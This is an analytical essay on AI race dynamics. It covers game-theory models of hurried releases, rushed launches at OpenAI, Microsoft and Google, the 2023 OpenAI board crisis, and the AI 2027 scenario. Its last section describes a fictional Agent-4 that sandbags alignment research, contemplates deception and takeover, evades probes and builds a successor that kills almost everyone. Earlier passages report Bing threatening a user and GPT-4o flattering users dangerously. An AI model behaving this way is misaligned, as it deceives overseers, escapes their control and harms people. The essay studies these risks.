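These numbers are correct only if the developers' errors are independent. Developers who read the same research and run the same tests will tend to make the same errors. If their errors were identical, the chance of a release would be 0.16 however many developers there were, and a vote wouldn't help, because the majority would be wrong as often as any single developer.

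A developer that understands the problem can correct for it on its own by asking how much it would trust its estimate if all the others had decided against release. A sensible bidder at an auction similarly bids below its own estimate, because winning suggests that everyone else thought the item was worth less. In an example where the step is as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of four people should act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. If our five developers used that rule, the chance of the harmful release would fall from 0.58 to 0.11, while a release with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 97% of the time. For this reason, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to the idea that the curse affects every kind of decision-maker.

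People can also agree to let somebody else decide. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, sums up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would lower the chance of the harmful release to 0.16. People are more likely to accept laws and professional rules. After two studies that some people thought could help someone make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such information and seek outside advice before publishing them.

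*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view, and observes that people often bring up the curse when they want to stop others from acting. In the model, each person is as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic, but the objection is reasonable where most people are too cautious. If regulators and developers tended to underrate new technology, letting the most optimistic person go ahead would partly correct for that.

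The curse can also defeat a pause that works only if every developer joins, because any one of them can block it. Suppose a pause would be worth +1 and each of the five developers judges it with the same errors as before. Each wrongly refuses with probability 0.16, so at least one refuses with probability 0.58. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A majority vote that bound all five developers would make both a harmful release and the refusal of a good pause much less likely.

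### Doubt about what the others will do

Two developers may judge a release correctly, both prefer to wait, and release anyway. Suppose each gets 4 if both wait, 3 if it releases alone, 2 if both release, and 0 if it waits while the other releases. A developer that expects the other to wait with probability *q* gets 4*q* on average by waiting and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, by releasing. Waiting is better only if *q* is more than 2/3.

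Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts but may each run off after a hare. It has two equilibria, one in which both developers wait because each is confident that the other will, and one in which both release because each expects the other to.

Trust can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose each company at first puts the probability that the other will wait at 0.75. Waiting is then worth 3 and releasing 2.75, so both wait. The companies then fall out over a lawsuit or poached staff, and each lowers that probability to 0.6. Waiting is now worth 2.4 and releasing 2.6, so both release and get 2 each instead of 4. The quarrel caused the release, though it changed neither the danger of the model nor what either company wanted. A fight inside one company could have the same effect if its rival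 couldn't tell which side would win.

Trust is also harder to maintain among many developers. If a single release removes the benefit of waiting, a developer with four rivals has reason to wait only if it sees at least a 2/3 chance that all four will wait too. If the rivals decide independently, it must believe each is about 90% likely to wait.

The prisoner's dilemma looks similar but has a different solution. It results from swapping two of the payoffs, so that releasing alone is worth 4 and waiting together is worth 3. Waiting then gives 3*q* and releasing gives 2 + 2*q*, which is always more. Each developer releases even when certain that the other will wait, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't solve this problem, but a penalty can. A fine of 1.5 for any release would reduce the payoff for releasing alone to 2.5 and for releasing together to 0.5. The game would then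 be a trust dilemma, in which waiting is the better choice if *q* is above one half.

Some races fit neither game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player got 2 points a round if both developed AI unsafely and only 1 if both were safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock, because both players are content with what looks like the bad outcome. Over a whole race, players who were always unsafe could expect 68 points each if nothing went wrong, against 59 for players who were always safe. Unsafe play was worse for both only if the chance of losing everything was above about 13%. Developers who think the danger is below that level prefer racing to both being safe, so better communication between them wouldn't slow the race. Players in the experiment also developed unsafely when they fell behind, as the weaker teams in *Racing to the Precipice*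 do once they know they are weak.

Fear of a rival can lead people to develop a dangerous technology even if the rival isn't developing it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, Rotblat told colleagues because Germany might be working on a bomb, and this started Britain's programme. Bostrom and colleagues add that Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat was smaller than it had seemed.

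Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder for rival states to count than missiles, and that people often misjudge its abilities. Two governments may look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead, and each may mistake the other's precautions for preparation for an attack.

### Deploying at an expected loss

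Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger may not make rivals stop if the disaster would hit both sides whoever caused it.

In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI first. The prize is worth *V*, the system is safe with probability *π*, an unsafe system costs each player *D*, and deploying costs *I*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the players can expect:

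leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected damage is the same whether a player leads or follows, so a player would rather lead whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying costs 10 and a disaster would cost each player 500. A player would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deploying is better than neither player deploying only if the prize is worth more than 137.5. With a prize of 100, the leader can expect to lose 30 and the follower 100. Each player therefore tries to deploy first to limit the loss to 30, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 137.5 the "suicide region". If a disaster would cost 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower limit stays at 12.5.

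Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a first strike avoids the war, so the more destructive the war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. A player that holds back in the AGI race doesn't avoid the danger, because its rival deploys anyway.

The result depends mostly on that last assumption. Suppose the rival will hold back with probability *q* if you do. With a prize of 100, waiting now loses 100 × (1 − *q*) on average, which is less than the 30 lost by deploying if *q* is above 0.7. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, deploying loses 130 and waiting loses 200 × (1 − *q*), so waiting is better if *q* is above 0.35. The size of the disaster matters again, because a bigger one makes waiting the better choice at a lower *q*. Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates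 by default. How well the model fits therefore depends on whether the rivals can still influence each other.

The result also changes if each player thinks it is the safer of the two. Suppose a developer believes its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. It then expects damage of 100 if it deploys first and 150 if its rival does. The difference of 50 is more than the cost of deploying, so the developer would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the more reason it has to go first. Tan calls this the saviour's trap, and says Amodei, Musk and Altman have justified building advanced AI partly by arguing that others would do it less responsibly.

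One of two such developers may be right that it is the safer one, and if so it is better that it goes first. But they can't both be right, and each has an obvious reason to overrate its own safety. Even the one that is right may deploy sooner than it would have without a rival, when another year of work would have made its system even safer.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can solve the problem, because they don't change the payoffs. One alternative is to share the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets about 48% of the prize. Another is to make developers put up a large deposit, which they forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To remove the problem completely, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the disaster. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much, though a smaller deposit would still help. Monitoring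 has mixed effects. A leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to be careful, but a rival that can see the leader is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system while it still can.

### The case that nobody has to race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. It identifies four assumptions behind the argument for racing: AGI is feasible soon, it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing or soon will be. Together these make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The paper then changes the payoffs in three steps. The last column below shows how likely the other side must be to wait before waiting becomes the better choice.

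| Step | Both wait | Race alone | Both race | Wait while the other races | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Waiting never pays |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Waiting never pays |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Waiting at best ties |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 1/3 |

The first change reflects the dangers of a race, which include war and misuse as well as AI that escapes control. Solving alignment would deal with only some of these. A race also undermines safety research. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when the results are bad. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

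The second change reflects doubts about how much a country would gain by winning the race. A country with slightly better AI than its rival may not be able to dominate it, and a long lead would be hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model's weights or train their own systems on its answers. Recursive self-improvement might produce a long lead very quickly, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its systems.

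Neither change makes waiting the better choice. In the third row, racing is as good as waiting if the other side waits, and better if the other side races. The argument therefore depends on the last step, in which the value of waiting together rises from 3 to 5 because countries would also cooperate on safety and check that everyone kept to the agreement. Someone who thinks such agreements are impossible would reject that step and still have a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say readers should focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, but here the order changes only if cooperation works.

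They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because racing can persuade a rival that it has to race too. In 2025 they thought no AGI race was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many of the best models had open weights.

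In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, still held that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urged the United States not to provoke it into doing so. Others point to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who in 2025 announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A nervous rival may act before learning whether China's government shares the company's plan.

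### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be before self-interest led states to stop. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, where pausing means developing AI with the greatest possible care. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins causes none. A state that pauses may therefore still win, but its chances are lower if the other races.

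Each state loses *C* in a catastrophe, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. The other three quantities that matter are the size of one state's lead, the winner's advantage *W* (how much worse it is to lose safely than to win), and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). Each has an even chance of winning if both race or both pause, but a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time. A state is better off pausing when *C* is above 1.6 if the other state pauses, but only when *C* is above 8.9 if the other state races.

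These two limits separate three of the paper's four "worlds". In Preemption, below 1.6, both states race whatever they expect of each other. In Trust, between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, above 8.9, each state pauses without needing assurance that the other will.

The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader does best to pause even if the other state races, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. But the state behind can raise its chances from 12% to 38% by racing, which is worth the risk to it. Assurances from the leader don't help, because that state would race even if it trusted the leader completely.

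The 15% risk is the authors' judgement. They say that typical forecasts of human extinction from AI are around 5%, but that researchers give higher probabilities for a wider range of catastrophes, and that between 38% and 51% of them see at least a one in ten chance. The model assumes that safety directly reduces speed, so if racing carries only a 5% risk, it also brings less of an advantage. An agreement to pause then requires more fear of catastrophe than before, with a limit of 2.9, while pausing alone requires less, with a limit of 5.2. Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 at the original 15% makes both easier, with limits of 0.8 for an agreement and 5.9 for pausing alone.

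Roussel and colleagues disagree with Tan because they make a different assumption about what waiting achieves. In Tan's model, a player that waits gets nothing and does nothing to reduce its risk. In theirs, a state that pauses removes the danger from its own system and may still win, so a larger catastrophe gives it more reason to pause. Both assumptions are extreme, because a pause would be unlikely to remove all the risk and waiting would rarely be as useless as Tan supposes.

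The authors, two of whom belong to the Future of Life Institute, believe that states increasingly see losing control as more harmful than they once did. Their evidence comes mainly from 2023 and 2024, when 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Britain's Bletchley Park summit and several governments set up AI safety institutes. These steps show that governments had become concerned, but not how they would weigh a catastrophe against winning. The authors also acknowledge that states are not single players. A president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term interest.

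Officials' public statements don't settle which world they are in. Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. If the two countries were level, that reasoning would make sense for any value of *C* up to 8.9, so his remark fits both Preemption and Trust.

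## Hurried releases at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, 2022 to 2025

Only the record of particular launches can show whether rivals hurried one another in the way game theory describes. That record consists mostly of leaks and interviews, plus some sworn testimony from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The witnesses could be punished for lying, but Musk owned a company that competed with OpenAI.

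### ChatGPT, November 2022

In a Reuters story that Inside Retail carried in June 2026, four people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with its new GPT-4 model in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to produce one as fast as they could. One of the four recalled that staff suddenly had two weeks to ship it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

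Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and, by its own account, held it back to do safety research. It launched Claude in March 2023. If both accounts are right, OpenAI hurried to beat a company that had chosen to wait, much as Rotblat's colleagues began work on a bomb because they feared a German one.

A Forbes article from February 2023, quoted in Willison (2025), gives different reasons. According to the article, Altman and colleagues shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised products. They returned to it in November, after those products had failed to catch on inside the company and while image generators such as Stable Diffusion were drawing attention to AI. Forbes published this within three months of the launch, whereas the people who spoke to Reuters were recalling events from more than three years earlier, when both companies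 were preparing to sell shares to the public. The accounts are compatible, since the failure of the other products could explain why OpenAI chose a chatbot, and the rumour could explain why it chose November.

Doubts inside OpenAI about ChatGPT were mostly about whether anyone would want it. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, recalled that executives spent a whole meeting on whether to release it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. Khaleej Times reported that some employees expected it to fail because a Meta chatbot had flopped a few months earlier. In a staff betting pool, the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users, but ChatGPT passed a million in five days. Many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise the launch had happened.

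OpenAI's board was not told about ChatGPT in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Helen Toner, an expert on AI policy who was a director at the time, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024). Two later directors replied that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable defence of not consulting the board about this product, since nobody foresaw its success, but it is less reassuring about how well the board was kept informed in general. Toner testified that the omission was no surprise because the directors were used to not being very informed, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge.

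ChatGPT did modest direct harm. It gave false and biased answers, and New York City's schools banned it to keep out machine-written homework. Its effect on competitors was much larger. Google's management declared a "code red", and within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release both Google and Microsoft had announced their own chatbots.

### Bing, February 2023

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added a chatbot to its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to people on a waiting list. "The race starts today," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against moving so quickly, because the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate and bizarre answers.

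Microsoft had already tried a version on users in India in late 2022. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to approve such releases but had not approved this one. Altman didn't mention the test to OpenAI's directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about it from an employee who took her aside after a December board meeting. At that meeting, Altman had said that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one.

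Some of the Indian users complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was rude and insulting. After the February launch, it treated many more people the same way. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It also threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns because the model became erratic in long ones.

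The evidence that Microsoft skipped the review is unusually good because the company eventually admitted it. When a former OpenAI employee described the Indian test to the New York Times in June 2024, Microsoft at first denied that it had used any OpenAI model. After the article was published, Microsoft confirmed that the test had included an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the joint safety board had approved it only afterwards. Nobody has shown that a review would have stopped the test, but it would have let the board ask about the results, which included an early warning of the behaviour that embarrassed Microsoft in February 2023.

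### Bard, February and March 2023

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. An advertisement showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

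In April, Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees, that Google staff had criticized Bard before its launch. One tester had called it "a pathological liar". Another had found that its advice on scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death. A third had asked the company not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed.

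Google launched Bard even though members of the team that reviewed products for risk had judged that it wasn't ready and could cause harm. Bloomberg reported that the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled them. But Gennai said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who decided on a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

The evidence of objections is stronger for Bard than for ChatGPT because Bloomberg had seen documents written at the time. The evidence of harm is weaker, since Bard's early faults, apart from the telescope error, were mostly the kind of wrong answers other chatbots gave, and no reported death or injury resulted from its diving advice.

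### Five days at OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's founders had tried to make sure that somebody could stop a dangerous release. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to put humanity ahead of investors. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Four of its six members voted to remove him: Toner, McCauley, the entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned as president the same day. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, heard the news moments before everyone else.

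On Saturday investors and executives pressed the directors to reverse the decision. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Thrive suspended the purchase and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman came back.

Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Directors also spoke briefly with Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under his leadership. Late that night, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group.

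By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined.

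### Why the board could not use its power

The directors had authority over OpenAI, but its staff could leave, and Microsoft owned the computers on which it trained and ran its models. Microsoft also had a licence to use the models and had now offered jobs to the staff. If the directors had held firm, the same people would probably have gone on building similar systems at Microsoft, where the directors had no authority. Toner reportedly told executives that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission, but the likelihood that the work would continue at Microsoft weakened that argument.

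Many employees also stood to become rich from the Thrive purchase, and the directors had offered them almost no reason to give it up. The directors explained very little even to Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *OpenAI #12* that they kept quiet largely to protect her. Their silence left Altman's allies free to describe the dismissal as a coup.

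Mowshowitz thinks the company could easily have carried on under somebody else if Altman hadn't threatened to break it up. On this view the directors lost through bad tactics, and might have won if they had published their case and had a successor ready. That is possible, but even a well-prepared board would have faced the offer from Microsoft. One attempt isn't enough to tell whether the board lost because of its tactics or because of that offer.

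Dismissing the chief executive was also a blunt way to control releases. Vetoing a single launch would have threatened far fewer people's jobs and savings, but the directors could only veto launches they knew about, and they hadn't known about ChatGPT or the test in India. Tech Brew (2026) observes that Altman's return left doubt about whether the board could veto key decisions at all.

### Candour or speed?

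Most of the evidence suggests that the crisis was not a fight between those who wanted to slow AI down and those who wanted to speed it up, though many people saw it that way. Lightcap told staff on the Saturday that the decision to remove Altman was not a response to the company's safety practices, and Shear wrote that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement on safety, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported during the crisis. WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired to review the events, found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision. Lightcap and the new board had an interest in saying so, but Toner, who had none, testified to much the same thing and said the reason was a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour.

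Mowshowitz thinks one alleged lie was serious enough by itself to justify firing Altman. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying Claude's release. Altman was unhappy about the paper and allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of it, though McCauley had not said this.

But some of the other alleged lies were about release decisions. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the joint safety board, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. The model was GPT-4 Turbo. Mowshowitz doesn't think the decision to skip the review was crazy, and objects only to the lie. Still, directors who rely on their chief executive to tell them which models have passed review can't oversee safety if they don't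 believe him. In a deposition that Piedmont Exedra reported, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them.

The directors therefore don't seem to have been trying to slow OpenAI down. But their defeat may have made it easier for the company to move fast, because it removed the people who had been asking for the paperwork. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Taylor and Summers, who had been in almost daily contact with Altman for six months, disputed the old board's account of him and described him as highly forthcoming.

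### GPT-4o, May 2024

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, and wrote a procedure for detecting catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. GPT-4o was the first big test of that procedure. OpenAI's leaders scheduled the launch for May 2024, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. One person told the Washington Post, in a story the Sun Journal carried that July, that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

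The three people who complained spoke anonymously, but a member of OpenAI's testing team confirmed the most important fact, that the tests had taken one week. The team member said this was enough time to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". The team had spent the preceding weeks rehearsing and had lined up evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that had already passed. A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it had held back some audio and video features for further safety work.

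The fallback plan addresses part of the criticism, because with a tested version in reserve, OpenAI could keep its launch date without having to release the new one. But a week may still be too short to notice that something is wrong, and OpenAI had warned its own safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that the company treated the procedure as an afterthought. Nobody has reported that the model had the catastrophic abilities the tests were meant to detect.

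Sutskever's resignation became public the day after the GPT-4o launch. Jan Leike, who had led a team with him on controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned the same week and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The departures are better evidence of a long disagreement about priorities than of a fault in one launch. Sutskever had been absent from the office since November, and Leike's quarrel with management began before the launch and concerned more than GPT-4o. OpenAI had publicly promised their team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. People who worked with the team later said it received only 1% or 2%, which OpenAI disputes.

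GPT-4o's most serious known fault appeared a year later, in April 2025, when an update made it flatter users to a dangerous degree. When one person said they had stopped taking their medication to follow a spiritual path, it replied that it was proud of them, according to Ynetnews' *'We messed up'*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later retired the model. Families who sued the company in 2025 over suicides and delusions allege that it cut short the original tests to beat Google. However, the tests that OpenAI rushed in 2024 were for dangers like weapons and hacking, so longer tests of that kind would probably not have detected flattery.

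### Shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, down from months. One of the paper's eight sources, who had tested GPT-4 over six months in 2022 and 2023, said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automation may well speed up existing tests, but it is less likely to speed up open-ended probing, which can take two months to find something new.

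OpenAI rewrote its safety procedure the same month. It said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the decision publicly, and it would keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Because this is a written policy, it is among the clearest evidence that competition affects safety standards. The policy applies to future models, so it can't show what caused any earlier launch.

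Anthropic faced a similar choice in February 2025, days before it was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its safety team worried that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and offered to work through the night for 72 hours to finish testing on schedule. Amodei told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. The story comes largely from Amodei, who had reason to tell it, and the delay did the company little harm. Still, the episode shows that a company under competitive pressure could miss a release date when its safety staff had a specific worry.

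### Would these products have shipped anyway?

All of these products would probably have come out eventually, but rivalry could have changed when they came out and how much they were tested first, to a degree that differs from launch to launch.

Bard is the clearest case. Google had shown a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but hadn't released it to the general public. It changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's success and announced Bard one day before Microsoft's event. That timing is hard to explain without competition. Many of Google's own testers thought the technology still wasn't good enough, which weakens the only alternative explanation, that it had just become ready.

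The Reuters account implies that rivalry moved ChatGPT's launch forward by about four months, from March 2023 to November 2022. The earlier date mattered mainly because of what the launch set off elsewhere. The model was already on sale to programmers, so waiting until March would not have kept people from using it.

The case of Bing is more mixed. Microsoft plainly wanted to take customers from Google, and one of its executives, Sam Schillace, wrote to colleagues that it would be a "fatal error" to worry then about things they could fix later. But Microsoft had begun the Indian test before ChatGPT came out, so the skipped review can't have been a reaction to ChatGPT's success. It may have been carelessness or ordinary eagerness to get a product working.

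The evidence that competition with Google set the date of GPT-4o's launch is circumstantial. OpenAI unveiled the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing looks deliberate, but no published document gives the conference as the reason. Companies also set launch dates because they need revenue or have made promises to investors, and they would do some of this even without a rival.

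GPT-4's release is evidence against a simple link between rivalry and haste. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and spent about six months on testing and safety work before releasing it in March 2023, at the height of the excitement over chatbots. Rivalry shortened that testing little, if at all. By 2025, when several companies had models of similar quality, testing had shrunk from months to days, which fits the idea that a narrower lead makes developers less careful. But OpenAI was also releasing models more often by then, each differing less from the one before, and a smaller change needs less testing.

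Rivals may also have copied one another's standards, so that each hurried launch made the next one easier to justify at another company. After GPT-4's release, Leike wrote to OpenAI's directors that the company was putting products and revenue first, and that others such as Google were learning to deploy faster and ignore safety problems.

### What early release taught

OpenAI has long argued that it can't find every problem in a laboratory and so has to release models gradually and learn from how people use them. Before it began offering GPT-3 to selected customers in 2020, for example, its researchers worried most about political disinformation. The misuse they found included spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies, which more testing for disinformation would not have revealed.

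Early release also gives everyone else time to adjust while the systems are still fairly weak. New York City's schools lifted their ban on ChatGPT after about four months and began working out how to teach with it. If OpenAI had waited several years and released something far more capable, schools would have had to adjust to a much bigger change. Even Toner's testimony partly supports the argument, since she described building AI models as more like alchemy than chemistry, with no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe.

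Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, relied on this argument after Bing's outbursts, telling Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He was probably right about the lab, but users in India had discovered them months before, in a trial small enough to stop or repeat easily. Bing's history supports releasing a model to a few people first and reading their complaints before releasing it to everybody.

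The flattering version of GPT-4o raises a similar difficulty. Before the update, some of OpenAI's in-house expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was misleading because people tend to enjoy flattery. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let judgements like the testers' block a launch even when the measurements were favourable.

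## The AI 2027 scenario and war games about AI races

Early chatbots were too weak for a hurried launch to do much damage, and no government has yet had to decide in a crisis whether to keep using an AI that might be both decisive and unsafe. The closest evidence comes from written scenarios and from games in which people play officials and executives. A scenario can show how a hasty choice could come about and which facts it depends on, and a game can show what people do when given those facts, but neither can show how likely the facts are. Players also face no real consequences for being wrong, so they may be bolder or more willing to cooperate than a real president would be.

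### The evidence against Agent-4

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a leading forecaster. They and their three co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

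In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has built Agent-4 by September 2027, and it is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and they make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-4, but relies on it to develop the next model and protect the company's networks. The hasty decision is therefore about internal deployment, which outsiders can't see.

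OpenBrain's safety team notices that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research when they add random noise to its workings. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been putting some of its ability into doing this work badly on purpose. The team also has probes, detectors trained to recognise internal activity associated with bad behaviour. These suggest that copies of Agent-4 often think about deception and AI takeover when their tasks give them no reason to.

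Neither finding is proof, because probes give false alarms and models often respond oddly to small changes. The team has also built deliberately treacherous models and found that its usual training wouldn't reliably correct or expose them. The team could therefore miss treachery in Agent-4, though this result doesn't show that Agent-4 is treacherous. Less worried colleagues add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure data centre with an older model, Agent-3, monitoring it. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 and build something easier to understand. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

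In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest, much as OpenAI's staff did when Sam Altman was fired in 2023.

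After the leak, the committee makes the decision, but the evidence is still inconclusive and the lead is still two months. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that stopping would give up the lead unless the United States could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

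### Two votes of six to four

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs disappear, but only because Agent-4 has become more careful. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November.

By then DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader, frightened by evidence that AI is misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and the race goes on. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after demonstrating that it would always refuse malicious requests. The demonstration is correct, but it only addresses misuse by customers. The danger comes from Agent-5's own goals, and Agent-5 eventually kills almost everyone.

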